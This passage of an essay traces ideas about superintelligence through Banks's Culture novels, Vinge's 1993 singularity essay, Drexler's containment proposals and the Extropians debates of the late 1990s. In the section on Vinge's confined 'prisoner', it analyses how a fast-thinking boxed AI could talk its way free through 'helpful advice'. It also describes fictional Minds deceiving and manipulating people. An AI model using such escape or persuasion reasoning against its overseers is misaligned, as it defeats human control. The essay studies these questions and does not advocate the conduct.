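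Fetlińska also suggests that Minds care for people because the two are alike. Minds have feelings, depend on bodies, talk, and tell stories, and she thinks this leads to empathy. Resemblance surely helps, but it doesn't guarantee affection. One drone in *Excession* says of humans that it "never could stand the squidgy great slow lumps".

Banks didn't mean any of this as a theory of AI safety. He told Roberts that he wasn't "terribly interested in the debates" about AI. He compared the debate over whether AI was possible to engineers' old arguments that no rocket could lift its own weight into orbit, made before anybody thought of building rockets in stages. He thought discussing what AIs would be like was worthwhile but premature. He had read *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec's book about machines that succeed us, and it impressed him, but he couldn't recall it changing his mind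 about anything.

### Plots, spies and mistakes

Banks invented the Culture to employ a mercenary, so it was morally compromised from the start. While preparing to write *Use of Weapons* (1990), whose hero is a superb soldier, he needed a society "basically on the side of the angels" that would still hire such a man for "dirty but justified work". In the finished novels, Special Circumstances does this work. It is the covert branch of Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations.

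Banks insisted that the Culture must be able to prove that its meddling generally does good, and the proof is always statistical. But only Minds could gather and analyse data about whole civilisations, so the humans who accept the proof have to trust the Minds' figures. Good's docile machine raises a similar difficulty, because people would have to trust what it told them about how to control it.

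Special Circumstances manipulates the Culture's own citizens as well as foreigners. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh, a bored champion of board games, gives in to blackmail and travels to the Empire of Azad, where success in a very complex game decides who rules. His playing helps to bring down the empire, as the Minds behind the mission wanted. Azad is so vicious that most readers are glad to see it fall, and they can easily forget that nobody honestly asked Gurgeh to take part.

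The Minds also make mistakes. Before the events of *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly encouraged a movement for equality among the Chelgrians, a species descended from predators and divided into strict castes. The result was a civil war in which billions died. Jacobs wonders why the Minds didn't foresee it. He concludes that, unless Banks was being careless, the Minds can manage people who speak their language and use their drugs but are much less able to predict anyone else.

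Jacobs is right that the Minds' power inside the Culture rests partly on having shaped its people. But a few failures don't show that the Minds predict outsiders badly. A forecaster who is right 99 times in 100 is still wrong once, and that error can be enormous when the forecasts concern whole species. Banks gave much the same answer when Roberts put the case to him. He said that even with good statistics and good intentions the Culture will never get every intervention right, and that it admits the mistake and adds it to the data so that later interventions take fewer risks. His answer is consistent, though it does little for the Chelgrians, whose disaster he called close to unique.

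In a later scene that is harder to excuse, the Culture sends an artificial assassin after one of the Chelgrians who plotted against it. The assassin kills him with great cruelty, though nobody else is there to frighten. Jacobs asks what would happen if Minds became sadistic. The scene is hard to reconcile with a civilisation that Banks called "nice", but it doesn't establish that the Minds have become sadistic.

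*Excession* gives the most detailed picture of Minds behaving badly. Members of an informal group of Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, decide that somebody must stop the Affront, an expanding species that tortures its subjects and its own females for pleasure. The Culture won't go to war without a good reason, so the conspirators create one by manoeuvring the Affront into stealing a store of mothballed Culture warships. Their motives are kind by Culture standards, but they deceive other Minds as readily as they deceive humans.

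The *Sleeper Service* is an Eccentric, a ship that has drifted from normal behaviour and nominally left the Culture. It has secretly built 80,000 warships. When the Gang asks it to help with the crisis, it insists on a private favour in return. Forty years earlier it had encouraged a love affair that ended in violence, and it wants the couple to make up. When the woman refuses to see the man, the ship's human-shaped representative hugs its knees and complains that it brought him all this way just for her. The ship has the resources of a planet and has rearranged two people's lives out of guilt, but it can't make them want to reconcile.

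The Culture's strongest taboo is against reading people's minds. Thought and memory are practically the only private property the Culture recognises, and any Mind could read them. The ship *Grey Area* does so, and the other ships despise it, call it Meatfucker and avoid its company, but they do not stop it. The taboo therefore restrains a Mind only if it cares what its peers think, as most Minds do. In *Look to Windward*, the taboo nearly leads to the loss of an Orbital. A Chelgrian arrives with a tiny bomb hidden in his head, and the Hub declines to read his mind but discovers the bomb by other means.

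Outside the Culture, some machines in Banks's galaxy have very different aims. "Hegemonising swarms" convert everything within reach into more of themselves, and the Culture keeps a special service to deal with them. In *Surface Detail* (2010), some civilisations run computer-simulated hells, where they torture copies of the dead for ever to frighten the living into behaving. Similar technology gives Culture citizens a pleasant afterlife.

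### The Outside Context Problem and the Sublimed

*Excession* is named after a perfectly black sphere that appears at the edge of Culture space and frightens even the Minds. It seems to be older than the universe and resists every attempt to examine it. Banks calls such a thing an Outside Context Problem, a threat that a society lacks the concepts to foresee. The narrator says that most civilisations meet only one, "rather in the same way a sentence encountered a full stop". His example is a prosperous island tribe that controls everything it knows about, until an iron ship without sails steams into the bay and men with guns announce that the islanders now have an emperor and owe him taxes. Banks got part of the idea from the computer game *Civilization*, in which a rival's battleship may arrive while the player is still building wooden ships.

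An Outside Context Problem is one that the people it strikes had no concept of, so most surprises and unlikely disasters don't count. The islanders could have estimated the chance of a storm or a raid, but they had no notion of a steamship. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Iain M. Banks*, from 1997, the interviewer asked where humanity's next Outside Context Problem would come from. Banks suggested a comet, rough treatment by aliens, or the Internet becoming sentient, and then said it would almost certainly be "none of the above and a complete surprise". By that standard a machine takeover doesn't qualify, because people have discussed it for decades, though the way it happened still might.

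The sphere also led Banks to change how he portrayed the Minds. His 1994 essay describes the galaxy as a playground for machines that know "everything except fear". Two years later, as Fetlińska documents, several Minds in *Excession* are plainly afraid. The *Sleeper Service* survives only because, in desperation, it sends a complete copy of its mind into the sphere, which then stops its attack and disappears. An epilogue reveals that the sphere was a sentient bridge between universes, which had assessed the local civilisations and found them not ready for whatever it had to offer. The Minds never learn this, so for once they are in the position that humans usually occupy in these books.

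Banks needed a way to keep such encounters rare. His galaxy had many civilisations before the Culture, and if they had all kept improving, the Minds would be minor figures. So he let civilisations that have advanced far enough Sublime, which means leaving the material universe and continuing as pure energy in the extra dimensions that some physicists propose. The Sublimed take almost no further interest in events here. *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) follows one civilisation through its last days before it Sublimes. The Culture has chosen to stay for now. Banks told Roberts that it wants to make the physical universe a better place and considers Subliming selfish.

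The civilisations that remain are close to the limit of their development. Banks told the science fiction website io9 that the leading ones have "nowhere to go" and nothing of real substance left to win, so they can only watch over others and sometimes step in. The Minds improve slowly. In *Excession* they joke that machines built some two thousand years before, or earlier, deserve only a small "m". AIs have been designing AIs for almost all of the Culture's history without setting off an intelligence explosion. Banks gives no technical reason for this, but he had a strong literary one, since he could not have used the Minds as characters if their intelligence had run away.

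Banks never uses the word "singularity" in the Culture series, and he said of the idea, "I'll believe it when I see it." Norman argues that the Culture has been through the singularity anyway. The Culture fits part of what Vinge meant by the term, because it has created minds far greater than human ones. But Vinge also meant that older ways of understanding the world would stop working, which hardly applies to a society whose members still fall in love, gossip and hold referendums.

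### Minds and Powers compared

Banks knew Vinge's work and, in the SFFWorld interview, listed him among dozens of favourites and influences. But Banks had been imagining the Culture since the 1970s and published the first novel five years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*, so the Minds cannot be based on the Powers. The two writers developed their superintelligences separately, and they disagree on nearly everything except how far such a being would surpass us.

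| | Minds | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Each runs a ship or an Orbital with up to tens of billions of people; they improve over centuries | Can outgrow a whole civilisation in seconds; seldom stay in touch for more than ten years |
| Motive | Curiosity, enjoyment, and a wish to do good | Mostly unknown; usually indifferent to people, occasionally predatory |
| Intelligibility | They chat and explain themselves, but hide some plans and all their deepest thinking | Scholars sort them into types and can seldom predict what they will do |
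| Who restrains them | Other Minds, good manners and their own character | The Zones and other Powers |

The difference in scale is partly due to which beings each writer focuses on. Banks has beings as remote as the Powers, such as the Sublimed and whatever sent the sphere, but he keeps them in the background. Vinge has machines of about human ability in the Beyond, but he seldom focuses on them. Comparing a Mind with a Power therefore means comparing a middle rank in one fiction with the top rank in the other.

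A Mind is easy to talk to because it was designed and brought up to live with humans, and because Banks needed dialogue. A real machine of the same ability might not be easy to talk to. Even if it were, its friendly conversation might not reveal what it was planning, just as the conspiring Minds in *Excession* are excellent company while they plot.

Humans restrain neither Vinge's Powers nor Banks's Minds. In Vinge's galaxy, people are safe where physics keeps the Powers out. The Culture has no such barrier, and its people's safety depends on many Minds of similar strength who watch each other and mostly share the same values. Other Minds could oppose the plot in *Excession* because they disagreed with it. But when the Minds of Contact decided in good faith to reform the Chelgrians, their shared values gave them no reason to object, and the Chelgrians had no say.

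## Vinge's 1993 essay and the case against confinement

Physics protects most people in Vinge's galaxy from the Powers, and the Minds' goodwill protects the citizens of the Culture. An Earth that built a superintelligence could count on neither. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay published a year after *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge (1993) argued that locking the machine up would not work as a substitute. The argument takes up a few paragraphs within a forecast of when such a machine would arrive.

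### The symposium

Vinge presented the essay at Vision-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. A volunteer group at Lewis had started Vision-21 to get engineers talking about technologies that did not exist yet. In the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers explain that they wanted keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields. They chose Vinge as a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose *Mind Children* had impressed Banks, was also one of the four keynote speakers.

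Vinge's warning does not seem to have dominated the conversation. The notes of his discussion session cover sculptors who design on computers, public access to the Internet, and the possibility that some groups would have much better information than others. They do not mention extinction or escape. The audience discussed the survival of humanity the next day, in Moravec's session.

A slightly changed version appeared that winter in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, and Vinge's fiction helped bring it there. The issue's guest editor wrote in an introduction to the essay that the singularity had "haunted" them since they read his novel *Marooned in Realtime*. The editor had invited Vinge to write about it and learned that he had just given a paper on the subject.

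### From the writer's wall to a date

Vinge began with the trouble writers of hard science fiction had in extrapolating, which he called "an opaque wall across the future". Writers could once place superhuman beings millions of years ahead, or reserve them for stories about galactic empires. Now even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall, because any society able to build one would have built superhuman minds first.

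This shows what novelists could imagine in 1993, but not when machines will outgrow us. Writers may fail to picture the next century because machines will have outgrown us by then, or because the writers have run out of ideas. Vinge noticed a related difficulty in his own work, where ideas that took decades to become commonplace when he started writing now seemed to take about eighteen months. He added that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

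He took the date from computer hardware instead. He listed four ways in which people might create a superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
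- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

All but the biological route depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Largely for that reason, Vinge expected a superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

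He did not show how he got from the hardware trend to those two years. He cited Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of a human brain in ten to forty years, which most participants at an August 1992 workshop on thinking machines had accepted. But he also expected the software to be tricky and to take longer than the hardware. He did describe what failure would look like. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and nothing would ever wake up. Instead, computers went on improving.

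Vinge took the idea of a runaway from Good and supported it with an analogy from evolution. Animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection does. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine running the same mental experiments at much higher speed would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. The analogy makes a large jump in speed believable, but it doesn't establish that one jump will lead quickly to the next.

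He also thought the decisive moment might surprise the researchers themselves. He imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models were "catatonic" and that the team was only "tweaking some parameters". The High Lab's scientists are in much the same position when their network becomes superhuman without their noticing.

### How the forecast stands

At the end of 2026, four years of Vinge's window remain. In his abstract, he made a stricter prediction that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". That deadline passed in March 2023 without a superintelligence.

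Some forecasters expect a large step towards one before the window closes. The AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI progress, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when a company at the frontier would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone, the date by which he gives it even odds, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. The milestone is a lower bar than Vinge's superhuman intelligence, because an AI could reach it by excelling at software alone. But an AI that took over the programming at such a company would also help build its own successor, which is how Good's runaway begins.

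If superhuman intelligence does follow by 2030, Vinge's guess will have been a good one. It was also bolder than Moravec's at the same symposium, since the notes of Moravec's session give 2030 to 2050 as the period when machines would overtake their makers. But Vinge's twenty-five-year window was wide, and he was less successful in predicting the route. He thought strengthening human minds with computers was very likely "a much easier road" than building an intelligent machine from scratch, whereas the AI Futures Project expects superhuman intelligence to come from machines. Vinge extrapolated from hardware, while the AI Futures Project's original model used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

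Vinge never considered the singularity certain. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) presented it as one of several scenarios and admitted he had long been "peddling" it. His list of his own nonfiction includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

Vinge's dates cover only the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence. He also forecast in 1993 that the human era would end shortly afterwards, and that forecast depends on whether people could control such a machine.

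### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge named two ways a machine could exceed a human mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster, while strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind, not only faster.

Vinge explained the difference by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He plainly thought that speed alone would not be enough, though he allowed that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

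The dog example shows that speed can't make up for abilities a mind lacks altogether. The argument for strong superhumanity also assumes that some kind of thinking is as far above ours as ours is above a dog's, and no example drawn from animals can establish that. Participants in the 1998 debate argued about this at length.

Vinge found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he made a few guesses. It would probably consist of many parts, some very competent on their own. Such minds could communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy pieces of themselves, merge them with pieces of others, and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He concluded that the classical idea of good and evil would no longer fit, because it assumes separate minds that don't change and can exchange very little.

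Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, and said that thinking about the strong model would give the best guesses about the world after the singularity.

### Drexler's proposal

In his passage on confinement, Vinge argues against Eric Drexler, who was known for his ideas about nanotechnology, the building of machines out of individual molecules. Like Vinge, Drexler (1986) believed that superhuman machines were coming and that they were dangerous, as he wrote in *Engines of Creation*. According to Vinge, Drexler held that people could surround such machines with "rules or physical confinement" and then safely examine and use their results.

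In the book this belongs to a larger plan, which also covers "replicators", microscopic machines that copy themselves. Its main steps are these:

1. Nobody can stop the research. Computing leads to AI in small steps, with no natural place to call a halt, and inspectors can't find software as they can find a nuclear reactor. If the democracies gave up the work, a more repressive state would take the lead.
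2. The democracies should therefore keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution". If they felt they might lose the race, they might well panic.
3. They should use the time to experiment inside sealed laboratories. Drexler imagined contests in which engineers, hackers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems would invent threats and defences and set them against each other.
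4. The best defences would become "active shields", automatic systems that hunt for dangerous machines roughly as white blood cells hunt for germs.
5. Trustworthy institutions, as open to public scrutiny as possible, would manage the whole process.

Drexler argued from precedent that the shields were possible, though he did not claim to know how they would work. Cells defend themselves against viruses, bodies against bacteria, and societies against criminals. These defences often fail, but they have succeeded often enough to keep life and society going. In each case the attacker and defender are similar in kind, and the defender has the advantages of home ground, stored resources and allies. Courts and other institutions restrain one another in the same way, and from this he inferred that "AI systems can control AI systems".

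Drexler's position is more careful than Vinge's summary suggests. He did not trust walls alone, and wrote that no fixed wall would withstand "organized malice" on a large scale. The weak point is that the defenders must match the attacker. Police can restrain criminals partly because criminals are no cleverer than the police, but a superintelligence might have no equal among its guards unless they were superintelligences too. The Culture relies on Minds to watch other Minds, which works because most of them are already decent.

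Drexler hoped for automated engineers that worked a million times faster than human ones. A single year of their labour would give the leading group defences with a million years of engineering behind them. Vinge used the same number in his essay, but there the faster mind is the one being confined.

### The prisoner

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to put themselves in the machine's place. He had little doubt that if you were shut in your house with only limited data access to the outside, and your masters thought a million times more slowly than you, then within a few years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

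In the magazine version, Vinge wrote only that you could come up with "a way to escape". The original wording makes a better argument because it identifies the means of escape. The owners keep the machine for its answers, so they can't block them without making it useless. Vinge had used the same idea in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where the humans at the High Lab accept the archive's safety precaution, which keeps all visitors away for six months.

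Vinge gave the ratio of a million to one but did no calculations with it. Five years contain about 2.6 million minutes, so at that ratio five years for the prisoner would be about 2.6 minutes outside.

| Time outside | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | about 17 minutes |
| 1 second | about 12 days |
| 1 minute | about 1.9 years |
| 2.6 minutes | about 5 years |
| 8 hours | about 900 years |
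| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years |

Suppose a jailer needs a minute to read a message and type a reply. The prisoner then waits nearly two years of its own time for each answer. It has plenty of time to write each message but little information to base it on. People who talk their way past a guard usually do it by trial and error, watching how the guard reacts and then trying something else. Vinge's prisoner can do this only two or three times in five years. However long it thinks, it won't discover that one jailer is in debt and another is afraid of the boss unless it already knew that or a reply reveals it.

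So a few years of fast thinking don't justify Vinge's confidence if the machine's only contact is with slow humans. But the jailers would presumably keep it for longer than three minutes. If they consulted it throughout an eight-hour day, it would get about 480 replies, which is plenty for a serious attempt at persuasion, and spend about 900 years alone with its thoughts. By Vinge's own account, a mind might not stand much more of this. He expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time, and he wrote elsewhere in the essay that a mind that never grows would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, which for this machine is a day or two of outside time. The jailers could also restart the program every morning from a saved copy, which would remember nothing of the day before.

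What the prisoner is connected to matters as much as how fast it thinks. If the data link leads to another computer that answers in a millisecond, the prisoner waits about 17 minutes for each reply and can collect up to 158,000 of them in its five years, which last less than three minutes for its jailers. It could then learn by trial and error. Vinge's conclusion is therefore much stronger for a machine with access to a network than for one that can only exchange notes with people.

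### What the argument takes for granted

Besides speed, the example assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, that it understands its jailers well enough, and that they will act on its advice. Vinge's wider case also depends on competition, which he expected to stop people from settling for a safer machine.

Vinge cast the reader as the prisoner, so it is easy to assume without noticing that a machine would want freedom, which it might not. People at the symposium raised a similar objection to Moravec's assumption that intelligent machines would keep a competitive drive because humans had designed them to win in the market. According to NASA's notes, audience members asked whether this drive would survive in minds beyond human comprehension or in beings that were practically immortal. They also discussed whether the machines might become addicted to pleasures of their own making and leave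 everybody else alone. Vinge allowed that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one that evolved from fighting animals. But a machine can have a reason to get out even if it doesn't value freedom. For example, a machine given the task of curing a disease would have a use for a laboratory outside its confinement.

The reader, being human, would also know a lot about the jailers from the start. A machine that had only ever handled chip designs would know almost nothing about people, and two or three short replies would not teach it much. In 1993 it was reasonable to hope that the first very capable machines would be of this kind. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including many accounts of how people deceive each other, so the assumption that a confined machine would understand its jailers now looks much more plausible than it did.

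The jailers have the most control over whether anyone acts on the advice. They could ask only for answers they can check, such as proofs of theorems, and refuse to build anything they don't understand. That would block most of the ways helpful advice could free the machine. But they would also lose most of what the machine could do for them, and somebody would have to keep refusing the cures and inventions it offered. Later experimenters tested how well people hold out in that position.

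Vinge's example does not involve strong superhumanity, although he thought it the better guide. His prisoner is a person who thinks quickly. He may have chosen this case because readers can imagine it, whereas nobody can describe the plan of a mind that is better in kind, as Campbell had objected. The choice also helps his argument, because if a merely fast human would get out, a better mind surely would. But if slow replies keep the fast human in, Vinge needs a separate argument to show that a stronger mind would escape. Such a mind could presumably learn more from each reply and do more with each message, but Vinge offered no way to judge how much more, so the essay does not settle whether it would get out.

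### Rules and rivals

As Vinge described it, the other part of Drexler's proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge compared these to Asimov's Laws, which forbid the robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction to harm people and require them to obey. He found the dream of such a machine wonderful, and imagined a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. People would live among "benevolent gods" in a universe they never really understood. Life in Banks's Culture is rather like this, except that the Minds are citizens and would not accept being called slaves.

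Vinge argued that nobody would stick to such rules, not that they were impossible to write or that a clever machine would find a way round them. Rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine "clearly inferior" to one without them, and competing companies and armies would favour the more capable and more dangerous version. He used the same reasoning against outright bans. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first.

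Drexler accepted much of this, including the claim that bans would fail because rivals would carry on. But he believed that a group with a large enough lead could accept a slower, safer machine without being overtaken. Vinge's essay needed an answer to that point and doesn't give one. Yet Drexler's own book gives reasons to doubt that any leader would feel secure enough to slow down. He warned that with advanced AI a lag of a single day could be fatal, and asked how anyone could be sure that some hidden laboratory was not about to make a breakthrough.

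The competition argument also assumes that owners gain more from unrestricted machines. But an owner gains nothing from a machine that escapes or turns on its owner, and a customer who wants reliable work may prefer the restricted model. Unrestricted machines win when the benefit comes well before the harm, or when the harm falls on other people. Both are likely with a technology whose worst failures nobody has yet seen. Still, the outcome depends on laws, contracts and what people believe about the risk. If every builder had to follow the same rules, a rule-bound machine would have no unrestricted rivals, so "intrinsically impractical" is too strong for this half of Vinge's case.

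### After confinement

After rejecting prevention and confinement, Vinge asked how bad things could get and answered "pretty bad". Extinction was one possibility, but he thought it might not be the most frightening. Superhuman minds would still have uses for components of about human ability, and these might be the nearest thing to people left. Some might only process signals. Others might seem very human, except for a single-minded devotion to their work that we would treat as a mental illness.

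Vinge still believed that people had some influence over the outcome, because they would start the process and small actions could have very large effects. He admitted that nobody might know which actions were right. He suggested putting more effort into what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to strengthen human minds, through which humans might become their own successors. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better tools for groups working together, and direct links to the nervous system. Even a link of 100 bits per second, he argued, would help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from a menu.

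Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer path in amplifying human intelligence, but reported that he had not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and a person with superhuman abilities would keep those instincts.

That leaves people dependent on how the new minds choose to treat them, as they are in Banks's novels. Vinge knew of one principle that might help, a "Meta-Golden Rule" of treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He remembered it as Good's but could not find where Good had written it. A superintelligence might follow the rule in case it ever met something greater than itself. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but said that most of his friends did not believe it.

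## The dispute over whether a superintelligence can be understood, from 1996

Vinge concluded that people would depend on how a superintelligence chose to treat them. If so, it matters whether they can predict anything about that choice. Subscribers to the Extropians list argued about this from 1996. Some held that humans could no more understand such a mind than a goldfish can understand its owner. Others thought that anyone who can think abstractly can follow any idea, given enough time and a good enough explanation.

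### "Power" becomes a general word

The word "Power" came into this argument directly from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In a glossary of transhumanist terms on his website, Anders Sandberg defined a Power as a posthuman being of "tremendous intelligence and capability" and credited the novel. He also credited Vinge with the term "perversion attack", which means breaking into someone's computers to use them against their owner.

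In the novel, Powers can exist only in the outer galaxy. The subscribers used the word loosely for any superintelligence that might arise on Earth. But *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of belief for people who wanted to bring about the singularity, leaves open whether improvement would stop at "superintelligences or Powers or somewhere beyond". This wording makes a Power something greater than an ordinary superintelligence.

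Vinge had designed the Powers to be remote from human concerns, so anyone who called a future machine a Power could easily assume that it would be remote too. Yet the scholars in his novel sort Powers into types and are right about some of them. In the novel, then, Powers are hard to predict, but people can still know some things about them.

Yudkowsky, then seventeen, took the stronger view. In November 1996 he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list. In the essay he tried, as he put it, to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). He also explained why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity, and offered a temporary meaning of life, which was to get there as fast as possible.

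Yudkowsky had taken the idea from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing a copy of *True Names* from the library and reading the sentence about a place where extrapolation breaks down. He thought at once that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. His account is very clear evidence of Vinge's influence, but he was converted by a remark Vinge made in his own voice, not by anything in a plot.

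### Sullivan's objection

Damien Sullivan, a student at the California Institute of Technology, answered the essay within two weeks. He had also read Vinge, and posted as "Twirlip of Greymist", a name taken from a correspondent in *A Fire Upon the Deep* whose messages look like nonsense. In *PHIL*, Sullivan (1996) quoted Yudkowsky's line "The Powers are beyond our ability to comprehend. Get the picture?" and replied, "No. I don't."

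Sullivan argued from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can do anything any other computer can, given enough time and storage. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. Sullivan inferred that a Power would differ from us only as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small one. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no reason to believe that another such difference separated us from a Power. He allowed that some ideas might be too big to hold in a human head.

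Yudkowsky joked that he had a "totally irrefutable answer" but that his reply came too early to include it. He asked instead whether someone who had lost their visual cortex, and with it all ability to imagine two-dimensional space, could understand a picture by M. C. Escher. He thought they could, but "only intellectually", as a puzzle about which parts are consistent with which. He suggested that a Power might likewise casually invent something that a human with unlimited memory would need billions of lifetimes to trace.

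That December Yudkowsky went further and predicted that Powers would think with basic units of meaning that our brains could not handle. He called such a step up a "Perceptual Transcend" and admitted he had invented the concept in "maybe thirty seconds".

Sullivan had shown only that a human could in principle carry out the steps of a Power's thinking, not that a human could understand it. A clerk can follow the rules of a calculation to the right answer without knowing what the calculation is for. But Yudkowsky concedes quite a lot with his example, since the person who cannot see can still learn which of Escher's staircases join up and answer questions about them. Someone who wanted to predict a Power's actions might be content with that sort of knowledge, provided it did not take billions of lifetimes to acquire.

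### Banks's Minds on the same list

"Mind" never became a general word the way "Power" did. At least nine posts to the Extropians list between April 1997 and March 1999 discuss Banks's fiction. The known posts are mostly from two conversations about the Culture as a society. No comparable discussion is known on SL4.

Some subscribers compared the two writers' worlds. In an April 1997 post, one placed the Culture among the civilisations of Vinge's Beyond and doubted that it could tolerate its neighbours, because its AIs were "just too damn bossy". A reply in the same discussion pointed out that the Minds have curiosity built in, so progress could continue as play. Whalen (1997) had joined a separate list for Banks's readers, hoping to meet people with extropian values, but complained in *The Culture-List (Ian M Banks)* that "statists" dominated it. Sullivan replied that the Culture itself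 was closer to anarchism.

Sullivan was Banks's keenest advocate. Writing as The Low Golden Willow (1997), in *LIT*, he suggested that the Culture was "the result of a civilized Singularity". He argued that Vinge saw everything speeding up into a cataclysm that people would survive as best they could, and that Vinge needed "hokey mechanisms" such as the Zones to keep humans in the story. In his view, Banks had noticed that the humans who start the process are social and civilised, and assumed they would stay so. Sullivan thought something like the Culture was as likely as Vinge's singularity. He also thought it would make better publicity, since most people would find the replacement of humanity horrifying and would try harder to stop progress if somebody told them it was inevitable.

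When another subscriber grouped the Minds and the Powers together in 1999 as superiors who had left humans behind, Sullivan said he would choose the Culture "for sheer fun and safety". He was expressing a preference rather than predicting which future was likely. In these posts, people used the Minds to picture life under superintelligences, but nobody used them to argue that humans could understand a real one.

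The two fictions appear together in Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a long essay that lists sixteen ways humans and superintelligences might continue to share a world. He rated Vinge's Zones "not plausible". He gave a low probability to a future in which people become superintelligent but their earlier selves live on in an archive, and described it as "The Culture meets A Fire Upon The Deep in Permutation City". He thought this future would probably be the most fun of the sixteen for a human.

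### Hanson's discussion, 1998

Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test any single claim, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists all 34, including Good, Drexler, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. None of those five replied, but thirteen others did. Vinge answered each of them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

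Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. This group mostly accepted that it was possible, and Vinge noticed that they most often objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Vinge had used a comparison with goldfish to show how little we would understand of our successors. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Language let our ancestors express ideas about almost anything, and theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems of this kind and narrow ones. We already have a general system, so whether we can understand another mind should depend on how much we know about minds. Hanson saw little reason to think new concepts couldn't be explained to us. Groups of people also manage things that no member fully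 understands. He expected our view of the future to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it always had, rather than stop at a wall.

This is a strong reply to the goldfish comparison, but it supports only a general sort of understanding. A programmer may know exactly how a chess program works and still not know why it moved its bishop. Hanson also overstated his case when he wrote that some "really stupid" computer programs could already understand nearly anything people explained to them in enough detail. The programs of 1998 could store such explanations but do little with them.

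Hal Finney pointed out that even creatures with no understanding of us can predict some of what we do. Butterflies do well by avoiding large animals, including people, and fleas and cockroaches have thrived around humans without knowing anything about us. Finney concluded that we might predict simple aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour while its mental life remained far beyond us. But a cockroach's habits can fail suddenly when people use insecticide, and human rules of thumb about Powers could fail in the same way.

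### Bostrom's three claims

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for several different things. He separated three claims:

- Verticality is the claim that technical progress will become extremely fast.
- Superintelligence is the claim that somebody will create one.
- Unpredictability is the claim that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

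Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even if both of the others were true. He pointed out that it rules out ever having the knowledge, which goes well beyond admitting that we lack it now. Anyone who really believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, since they could not predict the effects of their actions.

Bostrom thought some predictions about a superintelligence were fairly safe. It would probably spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light, and if several superintelligences competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. He expected a superintelligence's values to reveal much more, because people would choose those values and a very powerful being would then make the world conform to them. It would not abandon them for a nobler purpose once it was clever enough, he argued, because any such tendency is a feature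 of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

From this he derived what he called the track hypothesis. Each value that powerful people might plausibly choose leads towards its own end state, the arrangement of matter that contains the most of that value, and once the world is on one of these tracks it will stay on it. He recognised that knowing the track might not tell us much, since nobody knows, for example, what a universe with the greatest possible amount of pleasure would look like or how it would feel to live there.

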